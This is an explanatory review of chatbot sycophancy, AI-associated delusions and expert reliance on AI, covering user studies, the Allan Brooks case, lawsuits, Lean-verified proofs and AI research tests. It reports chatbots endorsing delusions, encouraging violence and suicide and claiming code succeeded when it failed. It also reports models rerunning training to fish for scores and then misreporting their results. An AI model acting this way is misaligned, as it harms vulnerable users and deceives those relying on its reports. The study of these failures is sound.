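Most often, the AI distorted reality by validating what the user already believed. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. The AI treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Users then raised larger suspicions, much as the user in Chandra and colleagues' model states her opinion more often each time the chatbot agrees.

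These figures measure potential harm, because a conversation can contain a dangerous answer that the user ignores. To estimate actual harm, the researchers looked for visible signs of it, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the AI wrote. They found actual distortion of reality in 0.048% of conversations and of action in 0.018%, but no clear case of distorted value judgements. The 0.048% includes moderate as well as severe cases, so it does not show that most severe cases led to harm.

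The researchers think actual harm is more common than the figures show, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But some users may have held the same beliefs for years and acted on them without encouragement. A single conversation seldom shows what someone believed beforehand, so a selection effect is possible. The figures also depend on the AI model's sorting, which was within one level of a human reader's rating more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

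In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI had added the same kind of rating to its training signals before the failed update of April 2025. Conversations with potential for distortion also became more common among the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the increase came from changes in the models, in who chose to leave ratings, or in how much users trusted AI.

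### Remedies and the models of 2026

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to use new training techniques and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. In a longer account that followed, the company said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even if users liked the model.

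Tests of models from 2026 suggest the problem has persisted. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had an AI model play a user who sent five messages and pressed for a particular answer. In one scenario, a worried employee wants help to justify manipulating test data. Eight recent models gave in or flattered the user in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 such conversations, though about two thirds of these failures were mild. The most common failure was dropping a sound position because the user insisted, without offering new evidence. About 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed nearly all of them.

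These rates do not measure how the models behave in everyday use. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed on only one version, they kept that version. Another AI model marked the responses, though it agreed fairly well with human markers.

The researchers then tried different standing instructions, which a developer can change without retraining the model. In one version, they told the models to put accuracy first. In another, they asked for the same firmness, along with warmth and attention to what the user had shared. To see whether firmness had drawbacks, they used 110 further conversations to measure how often a model ignored, misrepresented or dismissed what the user had told it.

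| Model | Instructions | Gave in or flattered | Cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| | Firm but warm | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| | Firm but warm | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A few paragraphs of instructions removed most of the sycophancy, which means the models could already resist pressure but did not do so by default. A cold tone can also undermine accuracy, because someone who feels dismissed may take the same question to a more agreeable chatbot. The researchers wrote the warmer instructions with their own marking scheme in mind, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. Pulipaka and colleagues add that nobody has yet established a way to train sycophancy out of a model, since even carefully filtered training data can produce it.

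Many chatbots also keep notes about their users, which can make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them slightly older, with messages from invented users designed to invite undue agreement. Without any notes about the user, the models agreed inappropriately in 0.2% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the average by 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The researchers suggest that developers leave the profile out when a question calls for correction.

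They also varied how open the user seemed to disagreement. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it and 34% from users who did not. People who most need an objection are therefore less likely to get one. Similarly, the user in Chandra and colleagues' model gets fewer chances to catch the flattery as her confidence grows.

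## Delusions among chatbot users, 2023 to 2026

In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. He reasoned that talking to a chatbot feels much like talking to a person, and that few users understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoid explanations of it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots. This was only a hypothesis, but users and their relatives then began to contact him about cases, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

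Journalists took up the name "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether it should become a diagnosis, prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has shown that chatbots cause the illness. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. This is close to the definition of a cognitive hazard, but many people in the news reports may have held false beliefs that were not fixed.

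### Allan Brooks's discovery

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, had no history of mental illness. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He had used the program for a couple of years, for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and had come to trust it. When he said that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". The AI policy researcher Helen Toner later read the transcript for a New York Times investigation, republished by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. She thought the replies changed at this point from straightforward and accurate to flattering.

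Brooks and ChatGPT then developed "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. Brooks, who had dropped out of high school, asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It answered "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs meant to break the encryption that protects payments. When they made little progress, it reported success anyway, and Brooks did not know enough to notice. On 15 May, at its urging, he warned the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and many cryptographers that their systems were unsafe. One expert replied and asked for evidence. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious. Two days later, it told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him. Experts ignore most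 such messages, so their silence was weak evidence either way, but Brooks had learned to count it in the theory's favour.

Over three weeks and about 300 hours, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. If someone thinks a discovery like his has a one-in-a-million chance of being real, and treats each reassurance as an independent opinion that is four times as likely if the discovery is real as if it is not, ten reassurances multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, and bring them to about even. But ChatGPT would apparently have reassured Brooks whether he was right or wrong, so the true likelihood ratio was close to 1, and fifty reassurances gave him no more evidence than one.

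Brooks's friends found the theory exciting. His brother told him to snap out of it, but when Brooks told ChatGPT this, it wrote a long reply explaining why he was not having delusions of grandeur, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026). By then Brooks was spending more than ten hours a day on the conversation and barely eating.

Brooks stopped believing in the theory after consulting Google's chatbot, Gemini, a second time. The first time, he had described the theory in leading terms, and Gemini had replied that if it were viable he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May he described the work neutrally, as a hypothetical case, and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini gave the chance that it was real as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He then pasted each chatbot's replies into the other for half an hour, until ChatGPT replied that the discovery was fictional after all.

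When The New York Times gave another version of Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of the original conversation to continue, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. The fresh start and the neutral question seem to have mattered more than the choice of chatbot. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had recently let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats, which makes a fresh start harder to get.

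Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was psychotic. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of the transcript and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his heavy cannabis use was significant, but Brooks said he had smoked for decades without trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks had gone three weeks without an independent answer, mainly because he kept asking the same chatbot. He gave up the theory within an hour or so of getting one, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed belief.

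### The chat logs of nineteen users

Brooks now helps to run the Human Line Project, a support group for people with similar experiences. Some of its members gave their chat logs to researchers, as did people who answered a public appeal or were referred by journalists. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 users, who had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations. The researchers drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviour, such as praising the user or expressing a suicidal thought, and had an AI model apply them to every message. The table shows how often the most common behaviours occurred, averaged across the 19 users.

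| Sender | Behaviour | Share of that sender's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Praised or encouraged the user | 65% |
| | Brought up awakening, consciousness or similar themes | 42% |
| | Gave the user or the conversation grand significance | 38% |
| | Overstated what it could do | 37% |
| | Summed up what the user had said | 36% |
| | Endorsed a delusion | 29% |
| | Claimed or implied that it had feelings or was conscious | 21% |
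| User | Expressed friendship for the chatbot | 22% |
| | Took the chatbot to be conscious | 21% |
| | Brought up awakening, consciousness or similar themes | 19% |
| | Treated the chatbot as a person or as having rights | 19% |
| | Endorsed a delusion | 16% |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. In a check of 560 labels, most human raters agreed with the AI model in only 61% of the cases it had labelled as showing a behaviour. They confirmed 13 of 14 labels for claims of consciousness, but only 4 of 13 for grand significance.

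Users in the study expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. According to the study's labels, the chatbot encouraged or assisted violence soon afterwards in a third of cases and discouraged it in a sixth. These proportions are also unreliable, because raters confirmed only three in ten of the labels for each behaviour. Still, some exchanges leave little doubt that the chatbot encouraged violence. One user believed that an AI company had killed his chatbot girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and then described retribution with her at his side. One of the study's 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

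All 19 logs came from people, or their families, who said that chatbots had done harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study therefore cannot show how often chatbots harm people. It also has no harmless conversations for comparison, so it cannot show that praise or talk of consciousness leads to delusions. If chatbots also praise contented users in 65% of messages, praise does not help to explain why these 19 people were harmed. In the logs that recorded the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to later models.

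After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as they did after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, but people who were already attached to it would also have talked longer and expressed their attachment more often.

### Who influenced whom

Chandra and colleagues had shown in a simulation that a flattering chatbot and its user could push each other towards a false belief. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for such a loop in the logs of the same 19 people. They modelled the chance that each message would endorse a delusion:

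log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + influence of the user's earlier delusional messages + influence of the chatbot's

Each delusional message adds to the influence, which then fades at a rate estimated from the data. The influence accumulates if new messages arrive before the effect of earlier ones has gone.

| Influence | Turns until half of it has faded | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
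|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message had by far the largest immediate effect, but more than three quarters of that effect was gone one turn later. The chatbot's own earlier messages contributed most to sustaining a delusion. A chatbot that stays consistent with what it has already written may prolong a delusion as much as one that flatters the user, although public discussion has concentrated on flattery. This consistency would also explain why Gemini rejected chronoarithmics in a new conversation and endorsed it when continuing the old one.

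The model fitted the logs much worse when Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user. They take this as evidence for a feedback loop, though not as proof of causation. A chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's next ones, but a third factor could produce the same pattern. For example, if a sleepless user spends an hour discussing telepathy with a chatbot, both will produce delusional messages close together, whether or not the chatbot's replies are changing the user's mind.

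### Patients, surveys and weekly users

Østergaard's group at Aarhus looked for cases in the electronic records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, Futurism reports. Chatbot use may have harmed 38 of the patients, according to Moore and colleagues. Most often it appeared to have worsened delusions, but Aarhus University's *New research* also lists possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Fortune (2026) reports that chatbots had relieved loneliness in 32 cases.

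Thirty-eight patients is about one in 1,400. The true figure could be much higher, because psychiatrists who don't ask about chatbot use are unlikely to record it. It could also be lower, because some patients may have been becoming ill anyway and turned to a chatbot as their illness progressed. Østergaard had made the prediction before he led the study that supported it, which is a good reason for other groups to repeat the search.

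In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed about 1,000 young American adults, with an average age of nearly 23. They asked how often and why people used AI, and whether their conversations with it had involved anything like a delusion. Based on a screening questionnaire, they classed 267 (28%) of those who had used AI as at elevated risk of psychosis, and the other 685 as not. Far fewer than 28% of young adults will ever develop a psychotic illness, so most of the high-risk group probably had only milder odd experiences. The survey measured risk and AI use at the same time, so a link between the two could mean that AI raises the risk, that people at risk are drawn to AI, or that loneliness leads to both.

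In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With about 800 million weekly users, that comes to 560,000 people. ITZine's *Студент подал иск против OpenAI, обвиняя ChatGPT в AI‑психозе* reports that one law firm now quotes this figure in its advertising. But schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide. If ChatGPT's users were typical, more than two and a half million of them would have it, and many would sometimes write things that sounded psychotic. OpenAI's estimate therefore shows how many people in trouble ChatGPT has to respond to each week, but not how many it has made ill.

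### A simulated patient

Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested how chatbots respond to delusional users by simulating one. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes the fictional user, "Lee", as depressed, withdrawn and increasingly convinced that reality was a computer simulation. The researchers based him on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. They compared five models' replies at the start of a conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116.

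GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly. GPT-4o at first denied having emotions or consciousness, but by the end it described itself as "an emergent mind". When Lee thought of stopping his medication, GPT-4o accepted that the drugs dulled his perception of the simulation and suggested keeping a log of what he noticed without them. When he wanted to write a letter explaining himself to his family, Gemini warned him that his family were part of the script and would try to medicate him or lock him up. Anyone who believed this would take their family's concern as confirmation, as happens in other self-sealing belief systems. Grok responded to talk of suicide with encouragement.

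GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better and became more careful as the conversation went on. GPT-5.2 refused to write a letter that presented the simulation as fact, and offered one in which Lee told his family that his thoughts had been frightening him. Claude urged him to stop and call someone. If chatbots tend to stay consistent with their earlier messages, as Mehta and colleagues found, a cautious start may help keep a conversation safe, just as a credulous one makes it worse.

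Lee's condition could not change in response to what he read, so the test shows what the models wrote but not how it would affect a patient. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a later study with a stricter script, also objects that the researchers tested only five models. It adds that they did not make the AI itself part of Lee's delusion, although users in real cases often believe that their chatbot has woken up.

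Shorter tests can give a different impression from long ones. Psychiatrists writing in *JAMA Psychiatry* gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that a psychotic person might make and 79 ordinary ones, according to The Washington Times (2026). All three often replied inappropriately to the psychotic statements. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that GPT-5 did better than the free version. A model that answers a single odd remark too politely may become firmer as the signs of illness accumulate, or it may get worse, and only a long test can show which.

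### New illness, worse illness or an old delusion

Some psychiatrists suspect that chatbots can make healthy people ill. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been sleeping little and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Darian DeCruise, an American student, says in a lawsuit that ChatGPT told him he had awakened it and encouraged him to withdraw from other people. A hospital then diagnosed him with bipolar disorder. That illness often first appears at student age, so he might have developed it without a chatbot.

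It is easier to believe that chatbots can worsen an existing illness. John Jacquez, a Californian with schizoaffective disorder, had three hospital stays before he used ChatGPT. He told Futurism (*Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years*) that he was stable from 2019 to 2024, and that in earlier episodes he had recognised his delusions and sought treatment. This time, he said, ChatGPT reinforced his delusions and he did not see what was happening. But people with this disorder can relapse after years of good health, and nobody knows whether he would have relapsed without ChatGPT.

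Other researchers consider these delusions an old kind with a new subject. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. Later patients had delusions about radio and television. The review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* cites recent patients who thought that social media platforms were reading their minds. If people who become psychotic take the subject of their delusions from the technology around them, reports of delusions about AI were bound to increase as its use spread, even if the number of ill people stayed the same.

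Unlike a television, a chatbot answers its user. *The Parallel Consultation* describes an "amplification spiral", proposed by Augustin and colleagues, in which the chatbot picks up the user's way of speaking, tailors its replies to what it knows of the user, and agrees. Together, these behaviours may help build a delusion as well as leave it uncorrected. Brooks's transcript contains all three. He told ChatGPT that he had always felt destined for something greater, and it then offered him a discovery of that kind, in his own terms and with constant praise.

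The proposal is plausible, but *The Parallel Consultation* stresses that case reports can only suggest such a mechanism, not establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* included seven articles on AI psychosis, none of which studied patients. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on invented users. Mehta and colleagues' results fit the idea of a loop, but also suggest that the proposal leaves out the strongest influence they measured, which was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages.

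The three accounts are compatible, and each may be right about some people. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's vulnerability and pattern of use combine with the chatbot's flattery and errors. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, shows how hard the causes can be to separate. The patient had been using a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience, and the chatbot described his symptoms as a spiritual awakening. The drug, the mania and the lost sleep could each have kept the delusion going.

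### Evidence that could settle it

The accounts make different predictions about the number of people who fall ill.

| If chatbots mainly... | First episodes of psychosis | Relapses among existing patients |
|---|---|---|
| make healthy people ill | Rise | May rise |
| worsen existing illness | Change little | Rise |
| supply a new subject for delusions | Do not change | Do not change |

Countries with national health registers, such as Denmark, could check this, but a small effect would be hard to see. Suppose a country normally has 1,600 first episodes a year. Chance alone will typically move that total by about 40 in either direction (the square root of 1,600). If chatbots caused a 1% rise (16 cases), nobody could detect it in a single year's figures, but a 10% rise would stand out. Seeing no rise would therefore rule out an epidemic but not a few hundred extra cases worldwide. A rise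 could also have other causes, such as changes in cannabis use or in how doctors record diagnoses. If chatbots only bring forward an illness that was coming anyway, first episodes should rise for a while and then fall below their old level.

AI companies could get better evidence by giving a new safeguard to a random half of their users a few weeks early and comparing the two halves. This would not require provoking delusions, which Mehta and colleagues rightly say would be unethical in an experiment. If each half had 10 million users, about 7,000 people in each would show signs of psychosis or mania every week, at OpenAI's estimated rate. A safeguard that cut this number by 5% would prevent about 350 cases a week, roughly three times the difference that chance would typically produce. The company would still have to check that users had improved, and had not merely learned to avoid words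 that set off the safeguard.

### Personas that pass between users

Users tell similar stories. Of the 19 people in the chat-log study, nine developed pseudoscientific theories and nine discussed whether AI was conscious. Milton describes two other members of Brooks's support group, who had never worked with him. One thought he was close to a unified theory of physics, and the other believed he had an equation linking his trauma to quantum science.

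In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on LessWrong, Adele Lopez argued that some of these beliefs spread from user to user. Lopez collected online posts by people whose chatbots had taken on a mystical personality and often talked about spirals and awakening. Some of these people shared prompts for others to paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar personality, along with texts meant to preserve a personality if the company changed or deleted the model. One of the 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study did something similar alone, asking the chatbot for a message that would keep its personality alive, then pasting it into many conversations and refining it.

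This fits Boudry and Hofhuis's idea of a cultural parasite quite well. A persona that persuades its user to copy and post its prompt will appear in more conversations than one that does not, whether or not the user benefits.

Shared themes are weak evidence of spread, however. Most of these people were using the same model, which may give similar answers to anyone who asks it about consciousness. Brooks's chatbot wrote a great deal about "resonance" and "emergence", though there are no reports that he had copied a prompt from another user. Lopez also found the cases by looking for people who posted about them, so the collection is little help in estimating how common they are. A better test would be to track one distinctive phrase or symbol and see whether it appears mainly in the chats of people who had already seen it online. If it appears just as often in other people's chats, it probably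 came from the model.

### Lawsuits and safeguards in late 2026

Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, in one of seven cases that two legal groups brought against the company that month. He wants OpenAI to warn users about psychological dependency, alert a user's emergency contact to signs of delusion, and submit to an independent monitor. His case draws on an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. In one conversation of more than 200 messages, Adler found that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and told him he was special in 91%. Adler used safety tools that OpenAI had developed, which suggests that the company could have noticed this behavior.

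More cases followed in 2026. On 1 July Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleged that ChatGPT had affirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ and encouraged him to end his life, though he had repeatedly told it about his medication. OpenAI told The Straits Times that it trains the model to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support (*California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm*). Later that month *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) reported a suit over the suicide of an Alabama woman with religious delusions. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the first seven cases, announced three more on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

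These are allegations, and a plaintiff's lawyers choose the quotations in a complaint from what may be thousands of messages. The courts also face a narrower question than the researchers do. Lines's lawyers have to show that a defect in this product contributed to what happened to one man. They do not have to prove that chatbots raise the rate of psychosis, because a company can be liable for making an existing illness worse.

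In August 2025 OpenAI introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It says it then worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses to distressed users by 65 to 80%. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, the model involved in most of the known cases. Some users had held online funerals when they expected to lose the companions they had made with it, so removing a harmful model may also hurt people who depend on it.

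The test with Lee suggests that the newer models are an improvement. Moore and colleagues would go further and stop general-purpose chatbots from claiming to be conscious or expressing love for their users. They also doubt that giving people a crisis line number is enough, since many of the 19 went through repeated crises while chatting. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tested a program that estimates how delusional the user's recent language is and adjusts the chatbot's replies accordingly. This substantially reduced the growth of delusional language over a conversation. Brooks's experience suggests that companies could also have a second model, which has not seen the conversation, assess any claim of a great discovery from a neutral summary.

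## Experts and leaders who rely on powerful AI, 2024 to 2026

Allan Brooks knew too little about cryptography to notice that ChatGPT's code-breaking programs had failed. Experts are harder to fool in their own fields, but many now use AI for work they could not do themselves or have no time to check. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay. Researchers said they would trade a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their AI coding agents for three months. Yet the agents completed only an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so someone still has to notice when they fail.

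### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that scientists who trust AI may believe they understand more than they do. In the illusion of explanatory depth, a scientist mistakes an accurate prediction for an explanation. The computer scientist Rich Caruana has described a program, trained on hospital records in the 1990s, that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. In the records, patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If a doctor had concluded that asthma protects people and sent such patients home, some could have died.

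Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. In the illusion of objectivity, they think a tool has no point of view, or represents everyone's, although it reflects its developers' choices and training data. If most laboratories adopt the same tools, science could become a monoculture that produces more but in which everyone is likely to miss the same things. This would weaken scientists' ability to catch their rivals' mistakes, which was Boudry and colleagues' main reason for trusting science more than the poison oracle.

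The warning rested mostly on experiments with the general public. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it more highly, even though nobody had explained it to them. People who looked up explanations online also overestimated their own knowledge.

Later studies support parts of the argument. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. The participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately.

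In early 2025 the research organisation METR tested 16 experienced programmers on software projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, it decided at random whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but programmers may still misjudge how much AI helps them, because they never see how long the same task would have taken without it.

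Qianyue Hao and colleagues looked for signs of a monoculture in 41.3 million scientific papers. In 2026 they reported that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that AI research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics. Most of the AI papers used older kinds of machine learning, and ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI. The study supports the prediction of narrower research, but it doesn't test the illusion because it didn't measure what scientists believed about their work.

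### Proofs that nobody had read

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems no fast algorithm can find even slightly better approximate answers. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

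Mathematicians could still accept the theorem, because it came with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether the prover is honest or whether the reader wants the theorem to be true. Blinding protected Langmuir's experiment from Barnes's expectations in much the same way. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs.

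Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and an unreleased Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper that a person could read. Within a day, volunteers had run the proof through several independent checkers, and two organisations had confirmed that the proof was valid and the theorem was stated correctly.

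They had to check the statement separately, because a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries about this more than about bugs in Lean. If someone mistranslates a conjecture into code, the program may accept a proof of something else. People can usually guard against this by reading the statement and its definitions, which are much shorter than the proof.

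A Lean proof also does not guarantee the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with a school-level example. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but their proof deliberately used the wrong factors:

wrong: (x − 1)(x + 1)²

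right: (x − 1)²(x + 1)

At x = 0 the wrong version gives −1 and the right one gives 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. A user who took this to mean the original argument was correct would have been mistaken.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof, released in September, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker. A mathematician who used the paper's stronger lemma would be relying on a result that the code does not prove. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have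 found two different proofs.

Experts can also misjudge what a correct result means. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to an account on SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Checking those papers in Lean would not have revealed the mistake, because it was about who had solved the problems.

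Lean also can't be used to decide which questions are worth asking. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the model solved under 10% of them. Mathematicians had already decided that these problems mattered. If they came to prefer questions that AI can settle, they would risk the illusion of exploratory breadth, even if every theorem were correct.

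They also want to know why a theorem is true. Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one. That version may well help, but the Lean certificate does not cover it. Until a reader checks it against the formal proof, finding it clear gives her only the feeling of understanding that Nguyen warned about.

### Research reports that readers have to trust

No program can check a report on an experiment the way Lean checks a proof. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower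 training. Fable's method produced no improvement, but Fable claimed one in its write-up.

Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until luck produced a better score. Fable's working notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them briefly, and Sol's left them out. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and chance typically moves each result by one point. The best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the old method. Every score is genuine, but a reader who sees only the best one will think the method works. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user had the same difficulty with a chatbot that told her only true facts but chose which ones.

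Epoch's staff discovered this because they had the models' logs. They also found that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, based its own method on part of the human one without mentioning the source. An executive who received only the reports would probably have missed both problems.

In another test, researchers gave AI agents six days and a $3,000 budget to answer questions from two unpublished papers, then asked those papers' authors to review the results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' own automatic reviews had already raised many of the same objections, and the agents had mostly responded by adding caveats. R&D World's *AI agents with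 $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* adds that when the review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

AI reports did better in a larger study. Researchers let 936 agents work for 12 weeks, then compared their 936 studies with recent human papers without showing which were which. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, the agents' papers scored higher for rigour and for matching claims to evidence, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or kind of problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Language models supplied at least some of the ratings. When assessment relied on the text alone, agents often overstated their findings and missed errors in their code. High marks for a well-written paper are therefore weak evidence that the experiment was sound.

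### Why a sensible manager gets yes men

Executives and officials often have to act long before anyone can check the advice they receive. In "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed that even competent staff may give agreeable advice to leaders who want the truth.

Suppose an executive thinks a new product will earn $12 million, while her analyst's research points to $4 million. If the two estimates are equally reliable, the best guess is $8 million. Sales figures won't be available for years, so she judges the analyst by how close his answer comes to hers. This is reasonable, because a careful analyst will usually come closer to any well-informed estimate than a lazy one. But the analyst has heard her talk about the product, so he shades his report towards her view:

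report = *w* × what he thinks she believes + (1 − *w*) × what he found

If *w* is 0.75 and he guesses her view correctly, he reports $10 million. She thinks his report is an independent opinion, so she averages it with her own $12 million and gets $11 million. She could work back to his $4 million if she knew *w* and what he had guessed. In Prendergast's model, managers know that their staff adjust their reports in this way but cannot fully correct for it, because they don't know what each person guessed.

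If a manager paid the analyst the same whatever he reported, he would have no reason to flatter her, but he would also have less reason to research carefully. Prendergast concluded that firms face a trade-off between effort and honesty when they can judge work only by opinion.

A company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings faces a similar trade-off, since users often judge an answer by whether it sounds right to them. A user's question may reveal her opinion, and a chatbot that keeps notes on her may have more clues to it. An official who asks why a new tax will work has shown which answer she wants. If five departments use the same model to draft their advice to her, she may mistake its answer for five independent opinions.

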